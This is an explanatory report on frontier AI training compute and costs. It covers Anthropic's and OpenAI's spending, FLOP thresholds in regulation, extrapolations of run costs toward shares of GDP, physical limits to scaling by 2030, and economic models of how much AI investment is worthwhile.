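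Outsiders can't check McCandlish's statement, and Anthropic has a stake in how people receive it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 1e26 FLOP as a threshold for regulating frontier models. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering it to 1e25. The disclosure supports that argument and makes Anthropic look efficient. But the lower threshold would bring more of its own models under regulation, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure hurts Anthropic competitively. The statement is probably true as worded, but it covers only released models.

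Anthropic has stronger models that it hasn't released. The accompanying research post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), gives the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training (lower is better). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that the chart by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the best public Claude. Anthropic hasn't said how much compute any of the three took.

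It is also unclear which compute to count. A developer can have a large model write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was trained partly on data written by Mythos. If so, its own training run could have used less than 1e26 FLOP, even though producing the same model would have required paying to train Mythos first.

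### How a smaller run produced a better model

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier whole-number generations of GPT had each used around a hundred times as much as the one before.

Until about September 2024, most developers used around a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models kept improving as developers put more compute into post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

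Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Under the old approach, a developer might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training give equal performance, for a total of $22 million. These figures are only meant to show the proportions, and Epoch AI's own guess for the cost of GPT-4.5 is more than twice the example's $202 million.

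OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training at that scale takes a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and the developer has to assemble suitable practice problems. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. So OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as far as it could and released it.

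The saving was partly a one-off. Post-training initially used about 1% of a run's compute, and by one estimate developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate it would match pretraining in eight months, and any further increase would raise the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI said that Astra came out of its biggest training run so far, which bears this out. Anthropic seems to have kept most of its runs small for longer, which Kaplan attributes to better methods. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 1e26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limits on how fast it does research.

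These changes make benchmark scores a poor guide to training costs. The table lists the pretraining losses that OpenAI published for four of its models in November 2026, along with the models' scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
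|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining loss, but their capability scores span 22 points because o1 and o3 are reasoning models. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Inferring compute from these scores would wrongly suggest that o3 was a bigger run than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI lists o3 among the models that took less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

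Pretraining loss isn't a reliable substitute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss has been falling about four to ten times faster since early 2026, but capability scores haven't accelerated to match. Loss also falls when a developer improves its data or methods, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a more expensive run.

### From one run to the yearly bill

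Spending rose steeply even as training runs became more efficient. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company filing that the Chinese business site 钛媒体 covered in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). It had spent $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares that fourfold annual growth with threefold growth at OpenAI.

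OpenAI still spends more than Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. This is planned spending, whereas Anthropic's figure is money already spent. Both figures are better evidence than anything outsiders can infer from chips or benchmark scores, but neither shows what a particular model cost.

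Anthropic's third-quarter bill was equivalent to nearly fifty training runs of 1e26 FLOP at $205 million each. It released far fewer than fifty frontier models in those three months, so it must have spent most of the money on other things.

Serving users takes a large part of what these companies spend. Epoch AI, relying on reporting by The Information, reports that Anthropic's expenses for 2025 came to about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. The other $5.6 billion covered inference, staff and everything else. OpenAI was projected to use about $9 billion of compute for research and development in 2025. If its total for the year was about $17 billion, as Brockman's figures seem to imply, research took roughly half, but the comparison is rough because the projection was made before the year ended.

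OpenAI's research compute alone cost about $5 billion in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4.5's final run, at somewhat under $500 million, would be less than a tenth of that. The Information had reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for the yearly write-down of research hardware, and Epoch AI doubled the write-down on the assumption that OpenAI was spreading the purchase over two years.

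Cottier and colleagues based their multiplier of 1.2 to 4 for development compute on evidence from GPT-3, two open models from 2022 and Meta's computing infrastructure. OpenAI was working on several models in 2024, so the comparison isn't exact, but multiplying the cost of a training run by four would now badly underestimate what a leading company spends on research in a year.

Experiments probably account for most of the difference. Researchers test changes to the data, model design and training method, usually on smaller models, and many of the changes don't help. The savings in the final run come from these experiments. For example, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development compute was probably higher than GPT-4.5's, even though its final run was smaller.

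Some full-sized runs also produce less than the developer hoped. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5, which was expensive to train, was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Anthropic's three internal models had brought in no revenue from customers by early December, but their training runs still count toward its costs.

Making training material also takes compute. Large models write synthetic data for other models to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed, and Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments for this. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

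A newer expense for AI companies is the AI their own researchers use. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. This use counts as inference, but its purpose is to develop the next model, so as it grows, splitting a compute bill into research and serving will become less informative.

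Higher prices account for part of the increase in spending. About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter spending went to short-term compute, which cost considerably more than the same capacity on a multi-year contract, so the company's use of compute has grown somewhat more slowly than its spending.

Programme costs have also grown faster than run costs. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year, some 92 times what it spent in 2023. At growth of 2.4 times a year, the cost of a run would have risen only about 15-fold over the same period, and the cost of Anthropic's typical run may have risen more slowly than that. A run of 1e26 FLOP costs at most 0.00016% of GWP, while Anthropic's yearly spending is 0.03%. The two companies together spend 0.07% of GWP, or 0.28% of American GDP.

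The cost of a frontier model depends on what the developer already knows. A developer with Anthropic's methods, data and staff could train a model like most of the 2026 Claude models for around $200 million. One that had to discover the methods would first need years of experiments, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's bills are a better guide to its costs.

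## Extrapolating training costs towards a share of world output

The cost of the largest training runs has risen for more than a decade, and forecasters often extend that trend until it meets some share of GDP. The date depends on today's run cost, its growth rate, the chosen share of GDP and the growth rate of GDP:

years until the lines meet = ln(target sum today ÷ run cost today) ÷ ln(growth of run cost ÷ growth of GDP)

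Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a growth rate of 3% enters as 1.03.

### When the lines meet

Suppose the most expensive training run costs $1 billion at the start of 2027 and the cost then grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues measured. One per cent of US GDP is $326 billion, or 326 times as much. If GDP grows 3% a year after inflation, the run's cost as a share of GDP rises 2.33-fold each year (2.4 ÷ 1.03). It reaches 1% of US GDP after 6.8 years, in late 2033, when the run costs about $400 billion. It reaches 1% of GWP only about a year and a half later, in mid-2035, because the world economy is just four times the size of the US economy.

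| Yearly growth in run cost | Reaches 1% of US GDP | Reaches 1% of GWP | Reaches all of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2035 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 2.4-fold | 2033 | 2035 | 2039 |
| 3-fold | 2032 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 3.5-fold | 2031 | 2032 | 2035 |

The dates depend most on how fast run cost grows. Going from 2-fold to 3-fold growth brings the GWP date forward by four years. Starting from $500 million instead of $1 billion delays every date in the 2.4-fold row by only ten months, and doubling GDP growth to 6% delays the first date in that row by three months.

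Estimates of the growth rate also differ. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, well above the 2.4-fold of Cottier and colleagues. The higher figure fits Epoch AI's finding that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the lower one comes from a sample that starts in 2015 and includes other kinds of AI. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* (2026) uses Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record training cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4. That is only a doubling each year, although the record covers only models with published estimates and could be missing a more expensive run.

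The dates also apply only to run cost. If the hardware costs twelve times as much as a three-month run, build cost reaches 1% of US GDP three years earlier, in late 2030. Programme cost would pass 1% even sooner, in 2028, if OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 tripled each year.

### Forecasts since 2018

The first widely cited trend came from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), an analysis better known as "AI and Compute". It found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years because the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

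AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6e23 FLOP. If training compute had kept growing tenfold a year, the largest run would have reached 1.6e32 FLOP by late 2026, about 300,000 times the 5e26 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest known run. The trend had already failed by 2021, when *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post on LessWrong, calculated that staying on it would take a run a hundred times the size of GPT-3. Much of the early growth came from researchers learning to use many chips at once. Most large results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight chips, and going from eight chips to thousands is much easier to pay for than going from thousands to millions.

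In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford the growth in training compute. He started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including experiments, and assumed that chips would get ten times cheaper every four to twelve years. Costs would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A private company willing to spend $20 billion could keep up for 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a US government willing to spend 1% of GDP, $200 billion at the time, could keep up for five or six years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a House committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years, which Carey called bold.

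Carey was right that the trend had to end, and he described his dates as upper bounds. But GPT-4, the most expensive run of 2023, cost about a five-thousandth of his figure of $200 billion. We can use affordability to estimate the latest date a trend can break, but not when it will break.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, extended OpenAI's trend in training compute at Google's cloud prices. On that projection, one run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Cheaper chips would delay the date for passing US GDP only slightly, to November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

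Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser gave those three dates to show that the trend would break, and they said it might already have done so. Two of the dates have passed, and a $1 billion training run is about one thirty-thousandth of US GDP. Their advice has held up less well. They expected progress to depend less on compute and more on better methods and specialised applications, and urged governments to prioritise skilled researchers over outspending rivals on computing power. Methods did improve quickly, but the leading developers also raised their compute budgets enormously.

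Later forecasts assumed slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) started from a $3.27 million run in 2022, assumed that costs would roughly triple each year, and projected that a run would cost 1% of US GDP in 2032, with a range of 2031 to 2036. On that projection, the most expensive run would cost about $500 million by the end of 2026, within the range estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra.

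Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of training one model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports this warning and his comment that the capabilities would have to be "quite good" to justify spending even 1% of GDP. Heim's date is still consistent with the data if costs grow at least threefold a year, but 2.4-fold growth would delay it to 2039. The same article gives an Epoch AI projection of $140 billion for a training run in 2030, which Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, called naive. Costs could still reach that level from $1 billion if they grew 3.4-fold a year for four years.

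Naive extrapolation predicted 2025 training costs better than Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, did. In August 2023 he suggested that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025, but the most expensive known training run of 2025 cost about a twentieth of that. His figure would have been closer if he was including the cost of buying the hardware.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, explicitly counted the hardware. It projected a data centre with a million H100-equivalents and a gigawatt of power in 2026, and a trillion-dollar one using 100 gigawatts by 2030. The 2026 projection was good. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and says the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt.

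His 2030 figures of $1 trillion and 100 gigawatts are no longer consistent. At Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion buys 20 gigawatts, and 100 gigawatts would cost $5 trillion. The $1 trillion site is more plausible than the 100-gigawatt one. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page records that the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and another three and a half years at that rate would produce a 20-gigawatt site in 2030. Known plans imply slower growth, at least in computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the leading site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, the leading site would have about 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million.

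Bertin Martens, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, projected in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (2024) that a single training run would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. He concluded that AI investment would become unaffordable within a decade unless productivity grew much faster. His projection implies a cost of $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion in late 2026. That is plausible at rental prices, which he seems to have used for his starting point, but high for a developer that owns its chips. His decade ends in 2034, so his main claim cannot be settled yet. In seminar notes from Princeton University, costs pass global GDP by the mid-2030s, far above any single run in Martens' projection, but the notes start from the whole world's $200 billion of AI investment in 2024.

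Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) is the most recent forecast here and has been one of the most accurate so far. It supplied the hardware projections for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Dean expected the world's AI chips to equal 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. In January 2026 the total was more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts growth at 2.6-fold over a year, which would bring the total to about 39 million by January 2027.

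Dean also expected the leading company's share of the world's compute to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, so concentration is rising slightly faster than he forecast. His forecast was easier to make than the others because it covered less than three years and he could check it against chip suppliers' expansion plans.

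### What could stop a run before 2030

Money is only one possible limit on training. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked how large a training run would be physically possible by 2030, assuming it lasted two to nine months and one developer could get only part of the world's supply of the resources needed.

| Limit | Supply available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
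|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Communication delays | Depends on chip networks | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4e25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, so the larger run would need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts. Power would add about 40% to the cost of the chips, so paying for it is easier than getting it on time, because new transmission lines in the United States take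 about ten years.

The bottlenecks in chip production were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, about thirty times the largest known training set. Developers usually increase parameters and tokens together, so thirty times the data allows a training run with 900 times the compute, or about 8e28 FLOP. Images and video raise the limit further. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which might remove the limit but would roughly double the compute needed.

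Communication delays matter because some steps in training have to wait for others. Training computes a model's layers in order and processes batches of data one after another. Chips can share the work within a batch, but very large batches improve the model little more than smaller ones, so adding chips eventually stops making the run faster.

Epoch AI combined the limits and concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, was likely to be feasible by 2030. This is a central estimate, and the low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data are all below it.

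Two years later, chip supply looks less limiting. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips. If total capacity also grows 2.5-fold a year from 39 million H100-equivalents, it will reach 1.5 billion by the end of 2030. Under Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions, one developer could train on 8% to 32% of that, or 120 million to 490 million H100-equivalents, above Epoch AI's earlier median of 100 million.

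Developers have not used all the computing capacity they have. At 40% utilisation, 39 million H100s could perform about 5e29 FLOP in a year, roughly a thousand times as much as Grok 4's training run. To reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year from Grok 4's size. That is slightly below the measured trend, but Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and nobody has disclosed a larger run since. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic says one reason is that developers want to settle the method through experiments before they commit to a long and expensive run.

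Growth may also slow because training runs can't keep getting longer. Their length has been increasing about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects it to approach a practical limit of nine months around 2027, because a developer who trains for longer finishes with outdated chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster.

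At today's H100 prices, a run of 2e29 FLOP would cost $280 billion to $410 billion. Epoch AI finds that compute per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, and four more years at that rate would cut the cost to between $55 billion and $85 billion, about 0.2% of US GDP. On Epoch AI's central estimate, a developer in 2030 would therefore run short of power before the cost of its run approached 1% of GDP, and so would a government with more money.

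After 2030 the budget may become the tighter limit. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, it argues, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. If the budget grows only as fast as GDP, at 3% a year, and chips improve at 49% a year, compute will grow about 1.5-fold a year, less than a third of the current rate.

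### The same ability for less money

Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold each year, which halves the compute needed for a given ability about every eight months. Its 2024 analysis of language models gave a range of five to fourteen months for this halving. Efficiency improves 1.8-fold a year at the slow end and more than fivefold at the fast end.

The central figure seems reasonable given recent models. Some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than a fifth of the compute that Grok 4 used about a year earlier, although training data written by larger models may account for part of the reduction.

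Prices for using AI have fallen even faster. David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of a fixed level of performance has dropped about 47% a quarter for three years, or thirteenfold a year (reported by Stewart 2026 in *The Epoch Brief*). But this is the price of inference, which also falls when developers accept lower margins or train small models to imitate large ones, so using it as a measure of training costs would exaggerate their fall.

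Training methods improve threefold and compute per dollar rises 49% each year, so training a model to a given ability becomes about 4.5 times cheaper a year. The table compares the cost of matching the ability of a model that costs $1 billion to train at the start of 2027 with the cost of the frontier run, which grows 2.4-fold a year.

| Start of | Frontier run | Matching the 2027 model |
|---|---|---|
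| 2027 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2028 | $2.4 billion | $220 million |
| 2029 | $5.8 billion | $50 million |
| 2030 | $14 billion | $11 million |
| 2031 | $33 billion | $2.5 million |
| 2032 | $80 billion | $560,000 |

So far, developers have mostly used efficiency savings to train better models rather than to spend less. A tenfold gain in efficiency is worth more to a company if it can keep its budget the same and sell the stronger model it can now train.

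The price of human-level AI is falling, which changes what the crossing dates mean. Meeting Cotra's median compute requirement, adjusted to 2026 methods, would cost about $84 trillion today. If that price falls 4.5-fold a year while spending on the largest training run grows 2.4-fold a year from $1 billion, spending would reach the price in late 2031, at about $66 billion, or less than 0.2% of US GDP. If methods stopped improving and only chips got cheaper, this would happen in late 2035, at $2.4 trillion, or 1.4% of GWP. Both dates are very uncertain because the requirement itself could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. But leaving out algorithmic progress can make a project that a company might afford look like one that only a large state could attempt.

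Rising frontier costs favour whoever can raise the most money and obtain the most chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) expects these costs to produce an oligopoly at the frontier, while older capabilities spread quickly as they get cheaper. A company can stay in the oligopoly as long as each model earns enough to help pay for the next. A government has more reason to fund training if it wants a capability years before companies would reach it, since a national project could spend more than the trend would predict at that point.

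Universities, smaller companies and poorer states do better by waiting. Waiting three years cuts the cost of a $1 billion training run to $11 million, if they can learn the new methods. With better chips but not better methods, they would still pay about $300 million.

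## Economic models of how much is worth spending

Waiting makes a model cheaper to train, but it also delays any revenue from it. Estimates of that revenue usually start from wages. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the world's labour pay at about $50 trillion a year, a little under half of GWP. If AI could do most of the work people are now paid for, its developer could recover a very large training cost with a small share of that sum.

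### A small share of the world's wages

Suppose a developer would keep 1% of labour pay as profit, or $500 billion a year, once its AI could do most people's work. The most it should spend today is:

break-even outlay = chance of success × yearly profit ÷ discount rate ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years of waiting

The discount rate reflects how much less investors value money that arrives a year later. At 10%, $500 billion a year forever is worth $5 trillion when it starts. If it starts in five years, it is worth $3.1 trillion now, and a one-in-ten chance of success reduces this to $310 billion. That is close to Cotra's cap of 1% of US GDP, but her cap covers only the final run, while the $310 billion has to cover all spending before the first profits, including experiments and failed runs.

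| Change to the example | Break-even outlay |
|---|---|
| None | $310 billion |
| Discount rate of 5% | $780 billion |
| Discount rate of 20% | $100 billion |
| One-in-a-hundred chance of success | $31 billion |
| Profits last only three years | $77 billion |
| Developer keeps 10% of labour pay | $3.1 trillion |

A company should probably plan for only a few years of profit, since the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year. On that assumption it would break even at $77 billion, about 1.5 times OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. Even a developer that was certain to succeed and to keep 10% of labour pay for ever would break even at $31 trillion, well short of the $84 trillion that Cotra's median compute requirement would cost today. On her estimate, it therefore makes sense to wait for the price to fall.

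Wages also overstate what AI could earn. If AI does a job for a tenth of the wage, customers keep the other nine tenths. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, which at an annual rate is 0.14% of world labour pay, and most of the revenue went on compute.

A government would calculate the benefits differently from a company. A company that replaces a worker with AI saves the whole wage, but the country gains only if the worker finds other useful work or the AI produces more than the worker did. But a government can count the benefits that customers get from lower prices. It should also consider what would happen without its funding. If companies would reach human-level AI three years later anyway, public funding buys only three years of extra output.

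### GATE: what a planner would spend

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025), simulates the whole world economy instead of guessing a share of wages. An imaginary *social planner* runs the economy for the benefit of a typical household. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips, and research on better chips and methods. The planner also divides the available computing power between training and inference.

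The compute module converts this spending into *effective compute*, which is FLOP multiplied by the improvement in methods since the start of 2025. Better methods raise the output of every installed chip, while better chip designs help only new purchases. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

Expanding the stock quickly costs more per chip, because factories and their equipment take years to build. Economists call the extra expense an *adjustment cost*. GATE's formula implies that the price rises above its basic level by this multiple:

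price multiple = [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × x)

Here x is the computing capacity added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, a is a timescale of two years, and χ is an exponent of 4. The price per unit is 1.3 times the basic price when 10% is added to the stock in a year, and ten times when 100% is added. When the stock is growing very fast, doubling the amount bought in a year multiplies the total cost by about sixteen.

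Epoch AI based the timescale on how long chip factories take to build, but chose the exponent mainly by judgement. Across the range of settings it considers reasonable, doubling the stock in a year could cost from 2.3 to 156 times the basic price per unit. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, which under the default settings would cost 24 times the basic price per unit. Chip prices have not risen by anything like that much, so the defaults probably overstate the cost of growth at today's scale.

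It isn't obvious whether lower adjustment costs would make the planner spend more or less. Each dollar would buy more chips, which would make investment more attractive. But building quickly later would also be less expensive, so the planner would have less reason to start early.

In the automation module, AI can do 10% of the economy's tasks at the start. With the default settings, that share begins to rise when capability reaches the equivalent of a 4e30 FLOP training run. Each further tenfold increase automates about another 15% of tasks, until AI can do all of them at 3e36 FLOP. Epoch AI based the 3e36 figure on Cotra's work, but it is about a hundred times her overall median. Using a hundred times more compute for inference can substitute for a tenfold increase in training compute.

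Inference compute then becomes "digital workers". On the hardest tasks, one digital worker needs 1e24 FLOP a year, or about 30 H100s running constantly at top speed. Renting them at November's price would cost more than $800,000 a year, so digital workers can't compete with most people on these tasks until chips or methods improve. On the easiest tasks, a digital worker needs only about one second of H100 time a year.

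GATE's production module combines people, digital workers and ordinary capital to produce output. It treats tasks as complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the others. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs surgeons. The default settings imply that if unlimited digital workers did half of all tasks and everyone moved to the other half, output would be roughly triple that of an economy where people did everything. This is before anyone built more ordinary capital. If nobody could change jobs, output would double.

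The planner then chooses the spending path that maximizes the value of households' consumption over time, discounted at 5%. Potlogea and Ho report that the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of GWP. Most of the benefit would come later, but the planner accepts lower consumption now because full automation is worth so much. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts spending on AI data centres and their equipment at 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026.

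To bring the figure down, Potlogea and Ho first assumed that developers would ignore most of the benefits their research brings to others, which barely changed spending in the first year. They then added a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together these changes lowered the optimum to about 15% of GWP, still far above actual spending. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes, or may know something the model leaves out, but they couldn't identify the main cause of the gap.

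Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also calls the $25 trillion figure dubious, and its announcement of *GATE* (2025) calls a similar result, with 20% of output going to AI, unrealistic. The default simulation also has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which the hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found hard to take seriously. Potlogea and Ho agree that this is extremely unlikely. Slow growth in 2027 would be only weak evidence against the rest of the model, though, because nobody made the investment that was supposed to produce the boom.

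Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thought its weakest assumption was that the degree to which people and AI complement each other stays the same as AI advances. An AI system that helps an experienced lawyer today might supervise or replace that lawyer later. He also noted that whoever controls AI research ignores both its harms and its benefits to others, so private spending could be too high or too low.

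### Davidson: paying in stages

GATE's planner commits trillions of dollars before AI earns much. In the 2023 model that Tom Davidson built at Open Philanthropy and described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, spending instead grows in response to results. Davidson assumed that AI's abilities improve continuously with more training compute and better algorithms. AI that can do some valuable work attracts more investment, which pays for larger training runs, and the resulting AI automates more work. Some of that work is research on chips and AI methods, so each dollar of later investment also achieves more.

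The speed of this loop depends on the *FLOP gap*, Davidson's term for the factor by which effective compute must grow to get from AI that starts to have a large effect on the economy to AI that can automate everything. GATE uses Davidson's idea too. Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000. If chips and methods keep improving at their recent rates but spending stays flat, effective compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and crosses the gap in six years. Epoch AI's measurements, which include rising spending, imply 10.7-fold growth a year. At that rate it takes four years. Automating the research itself would shorten the time further.

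According to Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson's central forecast was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. The forecast assumed that full automation would require about 1e36 FLOP, close to GATE's figure. Users can change the forecast's assumptions in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

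The user also sets the rules for how spending grows, so a funder can't use the model to work out how much AI is worth. But it makes the scale of funding easier to believe, because funders don't have to risk a quarter of GWP on AI that doesn't exist yet. They can use the results from each generation of AI systems to decide whether to pay for the next. The loop could stall if early systems cost a lot and automated only work with little economic value.

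### Why companies might spend too little

A developer pays the full cost of a discovery, but rivals can copy much of the discovery. Competition then lowers the price of AI, so customers receive most of the benefit. *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (Stanford Economic Review, 2026) argues that cheap competitors shorten the period in which a leading company can charge high prices. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about thirteenfold a year, which suggests that this period is already short.

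Financing becomes harder as the sums grow. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expect companies to rely more on debt because their operating cash won't cover their planned investment. They also note that share prices have risen much further than debt markets seem to justify. Lenders have good reason to be more cautious than shareholders, since they earn the same interest whether AI does well or transforms the economy, but lose money if it fails. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) adds that funding based on confidence could shrink after one period of disappointing demand, just as competition intensified.

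Large-scale automation could weaken demand. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that it would raise the share of output that goes into investment and reduce the share that goes to consumers, which could leave AI companies with too small a market to reward further innovation. This is a problem for the wage-based calculation, which depends on there still being buyers for what the AI produces.

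### Why they might spend too much

Companies can also overspend because they are spending partly to improve their chances of beating each other. *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* describes how a company ignores the profits that rivals lose to its new product. The company counts those profits towards its own return, even though society gains nothing when they change hands.

A textbook contest shows how large this effect can be. Five companies compete for a prize of $1 trillion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. The best strategy for each is to spend $160 billion, for an expected profit of $40 billion. Together they spend $800 billion. If they all spent a tenth as much, their chances of winning would be the same, but any company that cut its spending alone would be less likely to win.

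*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, builds a more realistic version using company accounts and disclosed deals. In this model, firms compete over time for a few dominant positions, and some of their spending is useful. In the conservative baseline, they invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount, so a third of the money is excess. When demand is less elastic, customers don't buy much more as prices fall, so extra capacity mostly takes business from rivals and the ratio rises to about three.

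Debt makes the race more dangerous because, if revenue disappoints, indebted companies have to sell specialised hardware when few others want it. This lowers the hardware's price and increases everyone's losses. AI companies also own stakes in one another, so one company's failure can cause losses at others. In this model, the boom can last only if AI turns out to be very productive.

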